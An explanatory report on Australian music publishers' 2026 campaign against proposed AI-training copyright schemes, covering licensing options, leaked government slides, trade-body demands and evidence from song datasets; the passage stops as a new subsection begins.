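# The Music Publishers' Campaign Against Australia's 2026 AI Copyright Proposals

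## Australian copyright law, the leaked proposals and the music publishers

During 2026 the Australian government consulted copyright owners and technology companies on how the law should treat the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. To train a model, a developer runs a very large body of text, images or music through it and adjusts it until it can produce similar material. A company that copies protected work for this purpose in Australia generally needs the owner's permission. Slides from the consultation became public in September 2026. In them, officials outlined two schemes, each of which would let a company train on work whose owner had done nothing to block it.

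Music publishers, the companies that own or manage the rights in songs for songwriters, opposed both schemes. In October their global trade body, the International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP), said that AI companies had already used songs by Kylie Minogue, Nick Cave and others without consent or payment, and accused them of asking lawmakers to "legitimise larceny". Ministers told critics that they were still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation. The publishers also wanted both, but used a stricter definition of "control" than the ministers did.

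### Who owns a recorded song

A recorded song carries two copyrights, usually held by different companies. For example, Nick Cave alone wrote the words and music of "Into My Arms", which Nick Cave and the Bad Seeds released in 1997, and the original release credits Mute Song as publisher. Their copyright covers the song itself, whoever performs it, so a choir that sings "Into My Arms" uses the song but not the recording. A separate copyright covers the band's studio recording. The original release names Mute Records, a record label, as the owner of that copyright, but labels trade catalogues, so the recording may have a different owner now.

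A singer may own no part of a song they perform. Cathy Dennis and Rob Davis wrote "Can't Get You Out of My Head", Kylie Minogue's 2001 hit, so when publishers complain about the use of Minogue's songs, the songwriter with the grievance may not be Minogue.

Different organisations license the two rights. For songs, the main licensor in Australia and New Zealand is APRA AMCOS, which combines the Australasian Performing Right Association, for performance and broadcast, and the Australasian Mechanical Copyright Owners Society, for copying. For recordings, the Phonographic Performance Company of Australia (PPCA) licenses broadcasters and venues, while labels mostly license copying themselves. A developer that copies the recording of "Into My Arms" into a training dataset uses both the song and the recording. A developer that copies only the lyrics from a web page uses only the song, so publishers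 have a stake in text chatbots that record labels lack.

### The trade bodies and their connections

ICMP's members include the publishing companies of Sony, Warner and Universal. The Australasian Music Publishers' Association Limited (AMPAL) is the trade body for publishers in Australia and New Zealand. Its chief executive, Damian Rinaldi, sits on ICMP's global board and chairs its Asia-Pacific group, which AMPAL says gives it access to "policy intelligence and advocacy support". AMPAL's directors include the managing director of Sony Music Publishing Australia, the regional head of Kobalt Music Publishing and the co-chief executive of Mushroom Music. Because of these links, the same factual claim about AI training from both ICMP and AMPAL does not amount to two independent reports.

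APRA AMCOS, whose chief executive is Dean Ormston, has a wider membership that includes songwriters and composers as well as publishers (AdNews, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations*, 2026). It earns its income by issuing licences. Annabelle Herd leads the record labels' trade body, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA). ARIA defends recordings rather than songs, which are AMPAL's concern, but Sony, Warner and Universal own large businesses in both recording and publishing.

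All of these Australian bodies were already involved in the government's deliberations. In December 2023, then Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus announced a standing forum on the subject, the Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group. The Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)* lists Ormston and Herd among the 20 members of the group's steering committee, alongside representatives of two technology trade bodies. AMPAL is on the longer list of participants, as are OpenAI, Google and Meta.

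### Why training needs permission in Australia

Training an AI model on songs involves copying them, which, unlike listening to them, can require a licence. A developer gathers files, stores them as a dataset, converts them into numerical form and passes them through the model, often more than once. Storing the files is enough to reproduce the songs, even if the finished model never repeats a line of them. Mondaq's *Australia's position on AI and copyright*, a lawyers' briefing, therefore treats training within Australia as requiring copyright owners' permission.

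The words "within Australia" matter because developers train the large models overseas and then offer them to Australian users, as Wolters Kluwer's *Australia's Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* points out. Australian copyright owners find it unfair that strong rights at home give them so little protection against copying abroad.

Australian law does excuse some copying without permission, under a set of exceptions called fair dealing. A user has to pass two tests. The use must serve one of the purposes in the Copyright Act 1968, and it must also be fair. Mondaq lists the purposes:

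- research or study (sections 40 and 103C)
- criticism or review (sections 41 and 103A)
- parody or satire (sections 41A and 103AA)
- reporting news (sections 42 and 103B)
- giving legal advice (section 43(2))

A company building a commercial chatbot or song generator does not obviously fit any of these. Research or study seems closest and might arguably cover a university project, but that would fall far short of a general defence for the AI industry.

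Under the American doctrine of fair use, a court can excuse copying for any purpose if it finds the use fair. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that Anthropic's training of its model Claude on books was fair use. An Australian judge who found the training reasonable would still have to find that it served a purpose listed in Australian law, and Mondaq considers it unlikely that Anthropic would have escaped liability in Australia on the same facts.

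### Exceptions and licences

Governments can change this position in several ways. For a songwriter, the main differences are whether the copyright owner can refuse permission and who sets the price.

| Arrangement | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Yes, by declining the deal | Owner and user, by negotiation |
| Text and data mining (TDM) exception | No | Nobody: the use is free |
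| TDM exception with an opt-out | Yes, but only by objecting in a recognised way | Nobody, unless the owner opts out and then negotiates |
| Extended collective licence | Usually, by opting out | A collecting society and the user |
| Statutory licence | No | The parties, or a tribunal if they cannot agree |

A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy works so that a computer can analyse them for patterns. Such analysis includes training AI and searching thousands of medical journal articles for drug interactions. Copying ordinarily requires the owner's permission, but under an opt-out it is allowed unless the owner objects. The owner therefore has to know about the rule, find the approved way of objecting and use it before the copying happens.

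Under a voluntary licence, the owner may deal alone or through a collecting society. Milicevic and Giles (2025), in *Copyright and AI*, explain that a user who thinks a society's fee or terms unreasonable can take the matter to the Copyright Tribunal. Under extended collective licensing, the society negotiates for its members and the law extends the agreement to owners who never joined. The advantage is that a user gets one licence for a whole field instead of thousands.

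Owners cannot opt out of a statutory licence, as Milicevic and Giles put it, and so lose control over both the use of their work and the payment for it. Australia already has several such licences, some of them for music. Copyright Agency, the collecting society for text and images, lists them in its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), including those for recording musical works and for broadcasting and publicly playing sound recordings. A band can therefore record its own version of a song already on sale without the songwriter's permission, subject to conditions and a royalty. Art Phillips, an AMPAL director, has described the rule that every other commercial user of music follows as "ask first, pay fairly". That is accurate for films and advertisements but not quite right for cover versions or radio broadcasts of a label's recordings.

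The broadcasting licence also shows why owners distrust prices fixed by law. Its old caps on fees stop the tribunal from considering what the recordings are worth now. However, Copyright Agency reports that the statutory licence for education costs less to run than a voluntary one, because nobody has to track who has joined or withdrawn, and that owners therefore receive better returns. The Agency saw no need for such a licence for AI, but it did not claim that statutory licences always leave owners poorer.

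### From the 2025 rejection to the "theft" speech

The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended in 2013 that Australia adopt fair use, partly to allow text and data mining (TDM), but the government at the time did not act on the recommendation. Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian and head of the Tech Council of Australia, revived the argument for a TDM exception in July 2025, according to iTnews' *Government rules out AI training exemption in copyright laws*. OpenAI and Google also asked for exemptions.

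On 5 August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, published an interim report on data and digital technology. It set out three options for copyright: leave the law alone, make licensing easier, or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. The third drew nearly all the attention. Wolters Kluwer quotes the Commission as saying the exception would not be a "blank cheque", because each use would still have to be fair. The Commission thought an exception might help Australian firms and institutes that build small, specialised models, but said it was unclear whether the makers of large models would move any training to Australia.

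The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the proposed text and data mining exception on 26 October 2025. She said in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that it would let developers use Australian work "for free and without permission". The next morning she told ABC radio that the government "will not be entertaining" such an exception, according to Information Age's *Govt rules out AI copyright exemption for tech giants*. ARIA and APRA AMCOS welcomed the decision.

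Rowland had left open a change to the law, though. The same release asked the reference group to consider whether AI needed a new paid collective licensing framework under the Copyright Act, or whether voluntary licensing would do. A consultation paper followed, with the options of keeping the status quo (Option A), a statutory licence (Option B) or an extended collective licence (Option C). The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA, 2025) preferred voluntary licences and opposed Options B and C, partly because they might disrupt a market that was already producing deals. Collecting societies disagreed about Option C. Screenrights, which represents film and television, surveyed its members and supported the option because it would give smaller owners better access to licensing. Copyright Agency thought it would bring little for text and images, where the agency already had voluntary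 arrangements.

By the middle of 2026, AI companies were weighing large investments in Australian data centres and wanted the copyright question settled. A Treasury briefing note, quoted in a July 2026 Mondaq overview, records Anthropic's position that it could negotiate with the larger rights holders but could not easily identify or pay a "long tail" of smaller ones. Anyone who wants to license the open web faces this difficulty, but songs are easier to license because one society already represents writers and publishers across Australia and New Zealand.

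In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that companies should not build or train AI on Australian creative work or journalism unless the artist has control, including over the work's price and value. He called anything less "theft". He promised that Australian law would state this explicitly, and said that no country had yet got the matter right.

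Rights holders took Albanese's speech as a commitment to their own position. AMPAL understood it to mean that "permission must come first", and ARIA (2026) understood it to mean that artists decide what their work is worth and who may use it. However, Albanese said "control", and the speech contains neither "permission" nor "consent". Someone who can block a use by objecting has some control. Control over price is harder to reconcile with anything but a negotiated licence, so the publishers' reading is the natural one on that point.

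The next day an interviewer asked Rowland whether the government was open to a flat fee or minimum payment for data mining. In *Radio interview*, Rowland said the government was "not revisiting" its decision on a TDM exception and would not trade away owners' control and payment, but she did not answer the question about a flat fee.

### The "AI on Australian Terms" slides

In September 2026 Rowland's department showed rights-holder groups slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". The ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, obtained the slides and reported on them, and David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled them in the Senate on Tuesday 15 September. The slides set out two options. Press accounts number these differently, so descriptive names are less ambiguous.

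Under the collective payment option, AI companies would pay for training through a central administrator or through extended collective licences with collecting societies, which would distribute the money. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, explains that the societies' deals would also cover creators in the same field who were not members. A songwriter who wanted to opt out would have to "digitally protect" the work.

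Under the quota option, a company would sign a set number of deals with rights holders. It could then train on any work that lacked digital protection without owing anything beyond those deals. Songwriters would still have to protect their work to keep it from being used, and those outside the deals who did nothing would receive no money. Officials gave no figure for the quota and no duration, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026).

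IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports that both options included penalties for companies that ignored an opt-out and protections for Indigenous cultural knowledge. The officials listed compensation, control and certainty among their principles, and they wanted certainty for AI companies as well as everyone else. Both options would also address the many small copyright owners. One would bring them into a licence they had not signed, and the other would let a company stop negotiating once it had enough deals.

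Michaelia Cash, the opposition's spokesperson on legal affairs, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That is close to the truth for the quota option, under which a songwriter with no deal would be in the position described in the third row of the table, except that the company must first have paid somebody else. It is a poor description of the collective payment option, under which the company pays for what it uses. That option resembles the extended collective licence that the government had been discussing openly since October 2025. Rowland had defined a TDM exception as use "for free and without permission". By that definition, ministers could say with some justification that they had never ruled out paid collective licensing, but they would have found it much harder to say the same of the quota. As recently as July, Mondaq had summarised the options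 then under study as all requiring some form of licence and payment.

Accounts of the slides differ in content as well as numbering. Information Age puts the quota option first and does not mention a central administrator. IBTimes UK, working from the ABC's reporting, puts the quota second. It describes the material open to training as online work, while Information Age describes it as any unprotected Australian material. The account that differs most is in a letter to Albanese of 19 October from dozens of media and creative organisations, which News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group, released. Its signatories wrote that AI developers would get a safe harbour in return for "donations into a funding pool" or a set number of deals, and treated extended collective licensing as a separate proposal. They cited the ABC's report and a legal blog, not the slides. EconoTimes is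 a minor outlet, but its version accounts for most of the discrepancy. It reports that a central administrator and extended collective licensing were alternative ways of running the same option.

The slides were a basis for consultation, not a bill, and the government had adopted neither option as policy. Pocock complained that ministers were telling the public one thing while presenting another "in consultation". EconoTimes reports that Rowland said on 29 September that the government was considering a broad range of approaches, favoured voluntary licensing and was not pursuing a broad TDM exception. A government consultation paper issued the same month set out the aim of protecting creators' control and payment while attracting AI training and data centres to Australia. It warned that unclear or heavy requirements could send projects elsewhere. The public had until 9 October to respond.

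## What the publishers said and what they asked for

Music publishers were campaigning against opt-outs a year before the "AI on Australian Terms" slides came out. In September 2025 AMPAL's chief executive, Damian Rinaldi, told a Senate committee that an opt-out was like finding your home full of strangers and having to ask them nicely to leave. His position was "licensing yes, exceptions no". *Our songs. Our stories. Our creativity*, AMPAL's running news page, reprints the speech.

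At that time the publishers were fighting a proposal to let companies use songs without paying. By the middle of 2026 they faced one that was harder to campaign against, under which companies would pay but would not need permission. In much of what they wrote that year, the publishers argued that money alone would not be enough.

### The July open letter and "No free pass"

On 1 July 2026, musicians, authors and trade bodies gathered at Parliament House in Canberra with an open letter to the government. The letter's backers included AMPAL, APRA AMCOS, ARIA, Copyright Agency, Screenrights and the Australian Publishers Association, which represents book publishers, according to the music news site Tone Deaf. ARIA's *Open letter* reports more than 4,000 signatures.

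The signatories claimed that all of their work had gone into AI systems without consent or payment. The song datasets reported in June supported only a much narrower claim. The signatories praised the government's 2025 decision, but said the AI companies now wanted "new funds" that would let them decide what to pay and when. They asked the government to get the companies to negotiate licences in Australia, and to "hold the line" until that happened. The government had not publicly proposed a fund, so the signatories were mainly responding in the letter to ideas they attributed to the companies.

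APRA AMCOS (2026) published four demands from the creative and media sectors the next day. Two of them, to keep standing with artists and to make Australia a world leader in AI that protects its culture, would commit a minister to very little. The more consequential demands were to keep the existing copyright framework and to use "government's power" to bring AI companies into genuine licensing agreements. The release did not specify which power. A minister can call a meeting, but under voluntary licensing either the buyer or the owner can walk away. The sector was asking the government to leave the law unchanged and also to produce deals that, by the sector's own account, the law had not yet produced.

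AMPAL issued its own statement that week, headed "No free pass", which now appears in its *Australia does not need to choose between AI investment and copyright*. In it, Rinaldi and four directors called on the government to reject any text and data mining exception or other "carve-out". Rinaldi said that AI companies needed permission and a licence and had to pay fairly, and that licensing was "already working". Simon Moor of Kobalt warned that an exception would undercut existing licences and disrupt negotiations in Australia and elsewhere. Damian Trotter of Sony Music Publishing went furthest, calling the "proposed evisceration of copyright" an existential threat and describing the data centres that Australia might get in return as "giant boxes in our suburbs". At that point the government had no public plan for an exception and had rejected the last proposal for one, though the September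 slides later gave the publishers more reason for alarm.

After Albanese's "theft" speech on 15 July, AMPAL welcomed his words and added two conditions. It wanted a framework built on transparency as well as consent and voluntary licensing. It also said publishers and songwriters must be able to choose "how, when and by whom" their works are licensed. The words "by whom" matter for collective licensing because an extended collective licence lets a society act for owners who never chose it.

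### The submissions to Parliament

Parliament's Joint Select Committee held an inquiry into AI between August and November. In the summary of its submission, AMPAL treats permission and payment as ordinary costs of doing business, like any other input to a commercial investment. AMPAL says it supports responsible AI investment, and asks what evidence there is that Australia's voluntary licensing market has failed, "or for that matter, even been tested".

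That question seems at odds with Rinaldi's assurance in July that licensing was already working. Her assurance is even harder to reconcile with the main claim of the other music submission, from APRA AMCOS, that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Both statements could be true if AMPAL meant deals abroad or with specialist music companies, and APRA AMCOS meant that the makers of large general models, who are the biggest buyers, had not sought licences in Australia.

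In a statement of 3 June, Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS said that the AI industry had had every opportunity to negotiate and had "chosen not to" (APRA AMCOS, 2026). The companies give a different explanation. Most of their training happens overseas, where they argue that they need no licence, and Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the committee, "You can't license the entire internet." Either account could explain why four years passed without a request. The lack of requests still supports AMPAL's narrower point that nobody can call the Australian market a failure when the main customers have never tried to buy.

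### "Legitimise larceny"

John Phelan, ICMP's director general, spoke to Guardian Australia in October. Digital Trends' *Kylie Minogue is the latest artist to have been caught* reports that he accused AI firms of asking lawmakers to "legitimise larceny", the most widely repeated phrase from the interview. IBTimes UK's *Kylie Minogue and Nick Cave's Music Used to Train AI Without Consent* also uses the phrase to describe what Australian policymakers were under pressure to do.

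Phelan was describing a change in the law that the companies wanted. The IBTimes UK headline changes the wording to "Legitimising Larceny" and puts it straight after the news that Minogue's and Cave's music had been used to train AI. Someone who read only the headline could think the phrase described that training, or something the government was already doing.

"Larceny" is a loaded word for copying, since a songwriter whose work goes into a dataset still has the song, though they may have lost a fee or part of a market. But Phelan's language was no stronger than that of Prime Minister Albanese, who had called training without the artist's control "theft" three months earlier.

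Phelan also said the companies were trying to "strong-arm" policymakers with the prospect of lost investment. Bleich had told the committee that Anthropic was not dictating terms and had only explained what the current rules meant for its operations, according to UA.News' *ICMP says AI was trained on Kylie Minogue songs*. Both were describing Anthropic's message that it would not train in Australia under the present law. As a motive, Phelan cited the high cost of developing models, investors' desire for returns, and lawsuits in the United States that have made a favourable law elsewhere more attractive.

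To support the claim about past training, Phelan cited a dataset of more than 12 million tracks, and ICMP supplied examples of Google's Gemini producing Australian lyrics. Phelan also said Australia was the outlier among 62 countries that had considered changing their rules.

Press accounts of the interview contain no list of demands, but one remark suggests how far ICMP's objection extends. Focus.ua's *Кайли Миноуг, G-Flip и другие*, a Ukrainian news report in Russian, has Phelan saying that the world's music industry was shocked by the idea of any statute or arrangement that might interfere with how Australian industries make contracts worldwide. That objection would cover a paid scheme as well as a free exception. The remark is translated, so it is weaker evidence than AMPAL's own statements.

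### The letters from abroad

News/Media Alliance released the letter to Albanese of 19 October. It has just over 60 signatories, most of them organisations of news, book and magazine publishers. About a dozen are music organisations, including the National Music Publishers' Association of the United States, Music Publishers Canada, the international and American record label associations, the Recording Academy and Songwriters of North America.

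ICMP, AMPAL and APRA AMCOS did not sign the letter. All three had already objected to unlicensed training in their own names, so their absence is not evidence of a split, but the letter cannot be cited as ICMP's or AMPAL's position. The only Australian signatories are the independent record labels' association and Country Press Australia, which represents regional newspapers. The letter is therefore mostly evidence of what foreign rights holders fear from an Australian precedent. The signatories wrote that other countries might follow it, and that Australia could become a place to "launder infringement" for a small payment into an underfunded pool.

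The publishers mainly objected that the reported proposals would let a company take work unless its owner had opted out through "burdensome registries" or technical means that do not work. They asked the government to reject the proposals, which they said would also breach several treaties.

The Digital Creators Coalition, an alliance of groups from film, music, publishing and other creative industries, sent Albanese a second letter on 2 November. The coalition named three kinds of intervention: statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and licensing quotas (Digital Creators Coalition, 2026). Unlike the October letter, this one cited the tabled slides directly. However, press accounts of the slides do not describe a statutory licence that owners could not opt out of. That idea was in the government's 2025 consultation paper, so the coalition seems to have been responding to two rounds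 of consultation.

The second letter makes the economic argument more fully. An owner with an exclusive right can reject a poor offer, which gives a company a reason to improve it. If the law turns the right into an entitlement to some payment, the company can use the work even if the owner refuses, so it has no reason to offer more. The coalition saw no market failure that would justify this change for generative AI, whose output can compete with the works it was trained on. It wanted the government to let licensing markets develop.

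### The demands one by one

**Permission before use.** The open letter ends by demanding no use without permission and payment. AMPAL later put "before" in capitals when it joined the "Not AI's To Take" campaign. Timing matters because a developer cannot easily remove a song from a model after training, so an owner who objects late may be able to affect only the next model.

**Negotiated payment.** AMPAL wants both sides to agree on a price, and the open letter rejects any arrangement "on the platform's terms". The letter objects that the signatories' work has already been used in AI systems but does not ask for back payment or name a sum owed. Copyright Agency told the government in 2025 that it would separately pursue compensation for unauthorised use.

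AMPAL says that songwriters must be able to refuse, whatever the price. The case is clearest for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander songs. The open letter warns that AI systems could irreversibly absorb living cultural heritage. A royalty is little help to a community that believes strangers shouldn't use a song. The singer Warren H Williams said at Parliament House that outsiders already record Aboriginal people singing in their own languages, take the songs away to mix and never come back.

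**Transparency about training data** is the least developed demand. AMPAL named transparency in its reply to Albanese but did not say what a company should disclose, when or to whom. Tone Deaf lists it among the coalition's aims, although the word does not appear in the open letter or in the four demands of 2 July. The other demands depend on it, since a songwriter who cannot find out whether a company copied a song can hardly bill or sue the company. Existing law seems less likely to satisfy this demand than the others, so asking the government to "hold firm on the existing copyright framework" is in tension with asking for "transparency".

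AMPAL rejects exceptions because they remove the need for permission, and it rejects levies and funds because they replace permission with payment.

### Why AMPAL rejects a levy or a fund

Linda Bosidis, an AMPAL director and co-chief executive of Mushroom Music, gave the reason in July: "A payment does not replace the right to choose." Under a levy, a company pays a charge and an administrator shares out the proceeds. The songwriter receives money but has no say in whether the company may use the song or in the amount. Bosidis said that once permission had gone, creators would become "a free resource for tech companies". "Free" is an overstatement, because a levy is a payment, but publishers expect the payment to be small for the reason the Digital Creators Coalition gave in its argument about bargaining.

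The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* argues the opposite. Its author heads Good Ancestors, an advocacy group that has proposed a permit for AI training and a fund for creators. The article argues that AI companies are looking for somewhere outside the United States to train their most advanced models, and are not on track to agree terms with rights holders. If Australia makes them wait, they may train in another country. Australian songwriters would then keep their right to refuse the use of their work but receive no money, whereas a fund would at least pay them.

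A levy could also cover companies that the right to refuse does not. Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* describes a charge on supplying a generative AI model in Australia, under which copyright owners would not have to prove that the developer had infringed any particular work. The charge could apply even to a model trained in California, where an Australian songwriter has no rights under Australian law.

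AMPAL's objection is strong against the Good Ancestors permit, which would let a company train on work without the owner's agreement. It is weaker against a charge on models trained overseas if the charge left the Australian right to refuse intact, because songwriters would then keep every choice Australian law now gives them. AMPAL rejected levies in general in its July statement and did not consider this version. Publishers may fear that a levy added alongside the permission requirement would later become an excuse to drop the requirement, but Bosidis made a different argument.

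### How the leaked options compare

Neither of the September options satisfies the publishers, but the collective payment option comes much closer than the quota.

| Demand | Collective payment option | Quota option |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before use | Fails for owners outside the society, whom its deals would cover anyway | Fails for everyone outside the company's deals |
| Negotiated payment | A society might negotiate, but an individual owner would not | Only owners with a deal negotiate; the rest get nothing |
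| Right to refuse | Only by digitally protecting the work | Only by digitally protecting the work |
| Transparency about training data | No reported duty to disclose | No reported duty to disclose |
| No exception, levy or fund | Payment through a central administrator could work much like a levy or fund | Works as an exception for unprotected songs once the company has enough deals |

The government could fix most of the problems in the first column. If a society licensed only the works of owners who had signed up, and other owners could stay out without having to take steps to protect their work, the scheme would become an ordinary voluntary collective licence, which publishers already use. The quota is harder to fix because it appeals to companies by letting them stop asking permission at some point, and requiring them to keep asking would abolish it.

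The quota would also weaken the bargaining position of owners who did get deals, because a company that needs a fixed number of agreements can start with whoever asks for the least. If a publisher held out for a better price, the company could fill its quota elsewhere and then be free to use any of the publisher's songs that lacked protection.

Both options rely on digital protection, which suits songs badly. The 19 October letter gave the example of robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to leave alone. A newspaper can put one on its own site, but a song may be on YouTube, on dozens of lyrics pages and in other people's cover versions, usually on sites the publisher doesn't run. A record label that controls the master recording may be able to protect copies of it, but the lyrics would still be available elsewhere. Press accounts do not explain whether a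 label's protection would also count for the song, or whether a publisher could protect a title once in a central register.

The penalties for ignoring an opt-out, which IBTimes UK found in the slides, would help owners who had opted out, but not those who had no practical way to do so.

### Who wants what from collective licensing

The July open letter brought together organisations that disagree about collective licensing. Screenrights, a member of the coalition, had told the government seven months earlier that it supported extended collective licensing for AI. Organisations on both sides could support the letter because it opposes funds and exceptions but does not mention extended licences. AMPAL's July statements do not name extended licences either, but its condition about choosing "by whom" a work is licensed would be hard to reconcile with them.

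A statutory licence has much less support. Screenrights (2025) said that it would be "totally unacceptable" to many of its members. Some had moral objections to working with AI developers after past infringements, some put a high value on licensing directly, and others feared for Indigenous cultural property. So although the society would welcome wider powers to license, it asked for members to be able to opt out.

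APRA AMCOS's position is less clear. After the leak, Ormston told AI companies, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price," according to Information Age. APRA AMCOS is in the business of issuing licences, and its offer puts less weight on refusing them than AMPAL does. The Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Music watchdog accuses AI firms of ‘stealing’ music from iconic artists* reports that APRA AMCOS warned of heavy losses without a "mandatory licensing framework". The phrase could mean that AI companies must obtain a licence, which is also AMPAL's position, or that owners must grant one, which AMPAL opposes. Ormston's other statements repeatedly call for the companies to come and negotiate, which favours the first meaning.

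The society and the publishers also have people in common. CISAC's *Tech giants delaying AI innovation, says music industry* identifies Jaime Gough as chair of AMCOS, the half of the society that handles copying. Gough was re-elected to AMPAL's board in November 2025. An open split between the two organisations is unlikely, but their commercial interests differ somewhat. An extended licence would give a society more repertoire to offer, while a large publisher that deals directly with an AI company can set its own terms.

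Large publishers have the most to lose from a scheme that stops them negotiating for themselves. Sony and Kobalt have catalogues big enough for a company to find a deal worthwhile, and Moor's remarks in July assume that such deals are already possible. Both publishers might also do relatively well under the quota, since a company could fill it fastest with big catalogues. Directors of such firms still opposed carve-outs, which suggests that they valued control over the price of all their songs more than the advantage the quota might give them.

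AMPAL speaks of publishers and songwriters choosing together. But where a songwriter has transferred the copyright to a publisher, whether the publisher must ask the songwriter before licensing a song for AI depends on their contract. A rule that companies must always obtain the copyright owner's consent would therefore protect the publisher's choice, but not always the songwriter's.

Songwriters with no publisher and no society membership are in the weakest bargaining position. They have the right to refuse a licence, but a large AI company is unlikely to negotiate with them, so voluntary licensing may bring them nothing. An extended collective licence could bring them a modest payment without any negotiation, as long as the society could find them. They would receive it because the licence covers work without prior consent, which is the feature AMPAL objects to. The remedy could be simpler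 for those willing to join APRA AMCOS, which is free, since a voluntary collective licence would then cover them with their agreement.

Independent musicians also disagree with one another. Williams, in *Government poised to betray creators in AI copyright grab*, describes an invitation from the music distributor LANDR to let it train its own AI tools on her released tracks in return for a share of 20 per cent of the revenue. She thought the opt-in relatively ethical but doubted that the royalties would amount to much. The musician Gordi wanted stronger protections and opt-out rights, according to The New Daily's *Musicians furious as watchdog warns AI is ‘stealing’ Aussie songs* (2026). Opt-out rights sound like the arrangement that AMPAL rejects, though Gordi may only have wanted some way to make companies stop, since even an opt-out would be of some use to an artist who believes that the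 copying is already happening. Another artist had told senators in October 2025 that an opt-out would set individuals against "global, billion-dollar companies".

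## Evidence that Australian songs were used to train AI

ICMP based its claim about past copying on a dataset that lists music by Minogue, Cave and the hip-hop group Hilltop Hoods, and on lyrics that Google's chatbot Gemini produced.

Press coverage of this evidence often fails to distinguish three claims: that a dataset lists a song, usually by title and link; that a developer obtained a copy of the song and trained a model on it; and that a model reproduces the song when asked. Each can be true without the others. A developer can leave out songs that a dataset lists, a model can reproduce only a small part of its training data, and a chatbot that can search the web can copy lyrics it was never trained on.

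### The two DISCO datasets

The dataset Phelan cited matches LAION-DISCO-12M, released in November 2024 by LAION, a German nonprofit that builds large datasets for AI research. LAION (2024) counted 12,648,485 songs by 250,516 artists. For each song, the dataset gives the title, artist, album and a YouTube link, but no audio. The researchers started with artists from various countries' charts and from genre playlists, then worked outwards to other artists on YouTube Music.

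LAION hoped the list would help basic research, and its suggested uses range from identifying a song's genre to generating audio. It strongly advised against using the list in industry or in finished products, but released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. LAION could license only the list, not the songs.

*SLEEPING-DISCO 9M* (Ahmed, Radonjic and Rabby, 2025) is more direct about generating music. Its dataset, Sleeping-DISCO-9M, was meant to give developers of music generators famous songs by famous artists with detailed labels, which earlier open datasets lacked. Tawsif Ahmed belongs to a research group called Sleeping AI, Andrej Radonjic to the firm Wynd Labs, and Gollam Rabby to a research centre at Leibniz University Hannover. They wrote a program to go through all of Genius, a website of lyrics and annotations, using a tool that gets past the site's protection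 against automated visitors. They then searched YouTube for a video to match each song.

The dataset covers 648,118 artists and links to about 8.8 million YouTube clips. The researchers call it "entirely a metadata and hyperlink dataset", so it contains no audio. They copied the lyrics of almost 9 million songs but left them out of the public version because, they said, Genius held exclusive rights in them. Those rights normally belong to songwriters and publishers. The researchers offered the lyrics only to academics whose intentions they had checked. The public version instead has "embeddings", strings of numbers that represent a lyric's meaning without spelling out its words.

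For publishers, this is the best-documented copying in either dataset. Three researchers describe how they copied millions of lyrics, very probably including Minogue's and Cave's, and do not mention asking the owners for permission. They defended the work as research under European law, and their licence bars commercial use of the dataset. They are not among the companies ICMP has accused.

Some of the YouTube links in Sleeping-DISCO lead to the wrong song, because the researchers matched songs to videos with similar titles. One of the four sample matches in their paper pairs a search for Ashwin Mentoor's "Messing With My Head" with a video of Mentoor covering a different song. LAION took its links directly from YouTube Music, which should avoid this problem.

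### The Atlantic's search tool

Most musicians learned of these lists in June 2026 from the American magazine The Atlantic. Its reporter Alex Reisner had found four song datasets by reading developers' research papers and searching the sites where they share data. The magazine's article *The Millions of Songs Mashed into AI-Generated Music* describes one dataset with 12 million tracks, one with 9 million and two with more than 100,000 each. The magazine's public search tool, AI Watchdog, shows which of an artist's works are in the datasets. It searches only the datasets, so it cannot show whether a model was trained on a particular work.

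The tool's entry for the LAION dataset, which the music technology site CDM (2026) quotes, gives 12,320,916 tracks, or 91 years of music. That is about 330,000 fewer than LAION announced. According to the entry, LAION has also received funding from Emad Mostaque, co-founder and former chief executive of the AI developer Stability AI. This funding links the dataset to the AI industry but is not evidence that Stability used it.

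Hobday's *Aussie music stars furious at big AI song scrape*, a report for the news agency AAP, says two Australian musicians found their work among the scraped songs. Darren Hayes, formerly of Savage Garden, found everything from his 30-year recording career, and Paul Dempsey found the whole catalogue of his band Something for Kate. Hobday says Sleeping-DISCO contains 9.7 million YouTube tracks, rather more than its makers report. Hobday also says it includes Genius lyrics, but only the version its makers withheld does.

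APRA AMCOS found 940 Minogue songs in a single dataset, according to Star Observer's *AI Firms Accused Of Stealing Kylie Minogue Music*, while Open Forum's *The song does not remain the same* reports 182 in the list of 12 million. Both figures could be correct if APRA AMCOS was counting entries in Sleeping-DISCO. Minogue has released far fewer than 940 different songs, so that figure probably includes remixes, live versions and duplicates.

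The Atlantic warned users about duplicates. Simpson, in *Is your track in the datasets*, quotes its advice that a listing is "not definitive proof" that a song was used, because AI companies may omit some works when they train. A song's absence doesn't prove that it wasn't used, either, since companies often use several datasets.

APRA AMCOS did not repeat this caution. Ormston said of the AI companies, "we can show you exactly what they have already taken." Others then enlarged the claim. The music news site Noise11 (2026) reported that thousands of songs by local artists appeared in the datasets. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Companies Accused of Stealing Australian and New Zealand Music* (2026), AI companies used "millions" of songs by Australian and New Zealand artists. The datasets list millions of songs, but these come from around the world.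 The OECD says that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

### From a listing to a trained model

Several things have to happen before a song on one of these lists becomes part of a commercial product.

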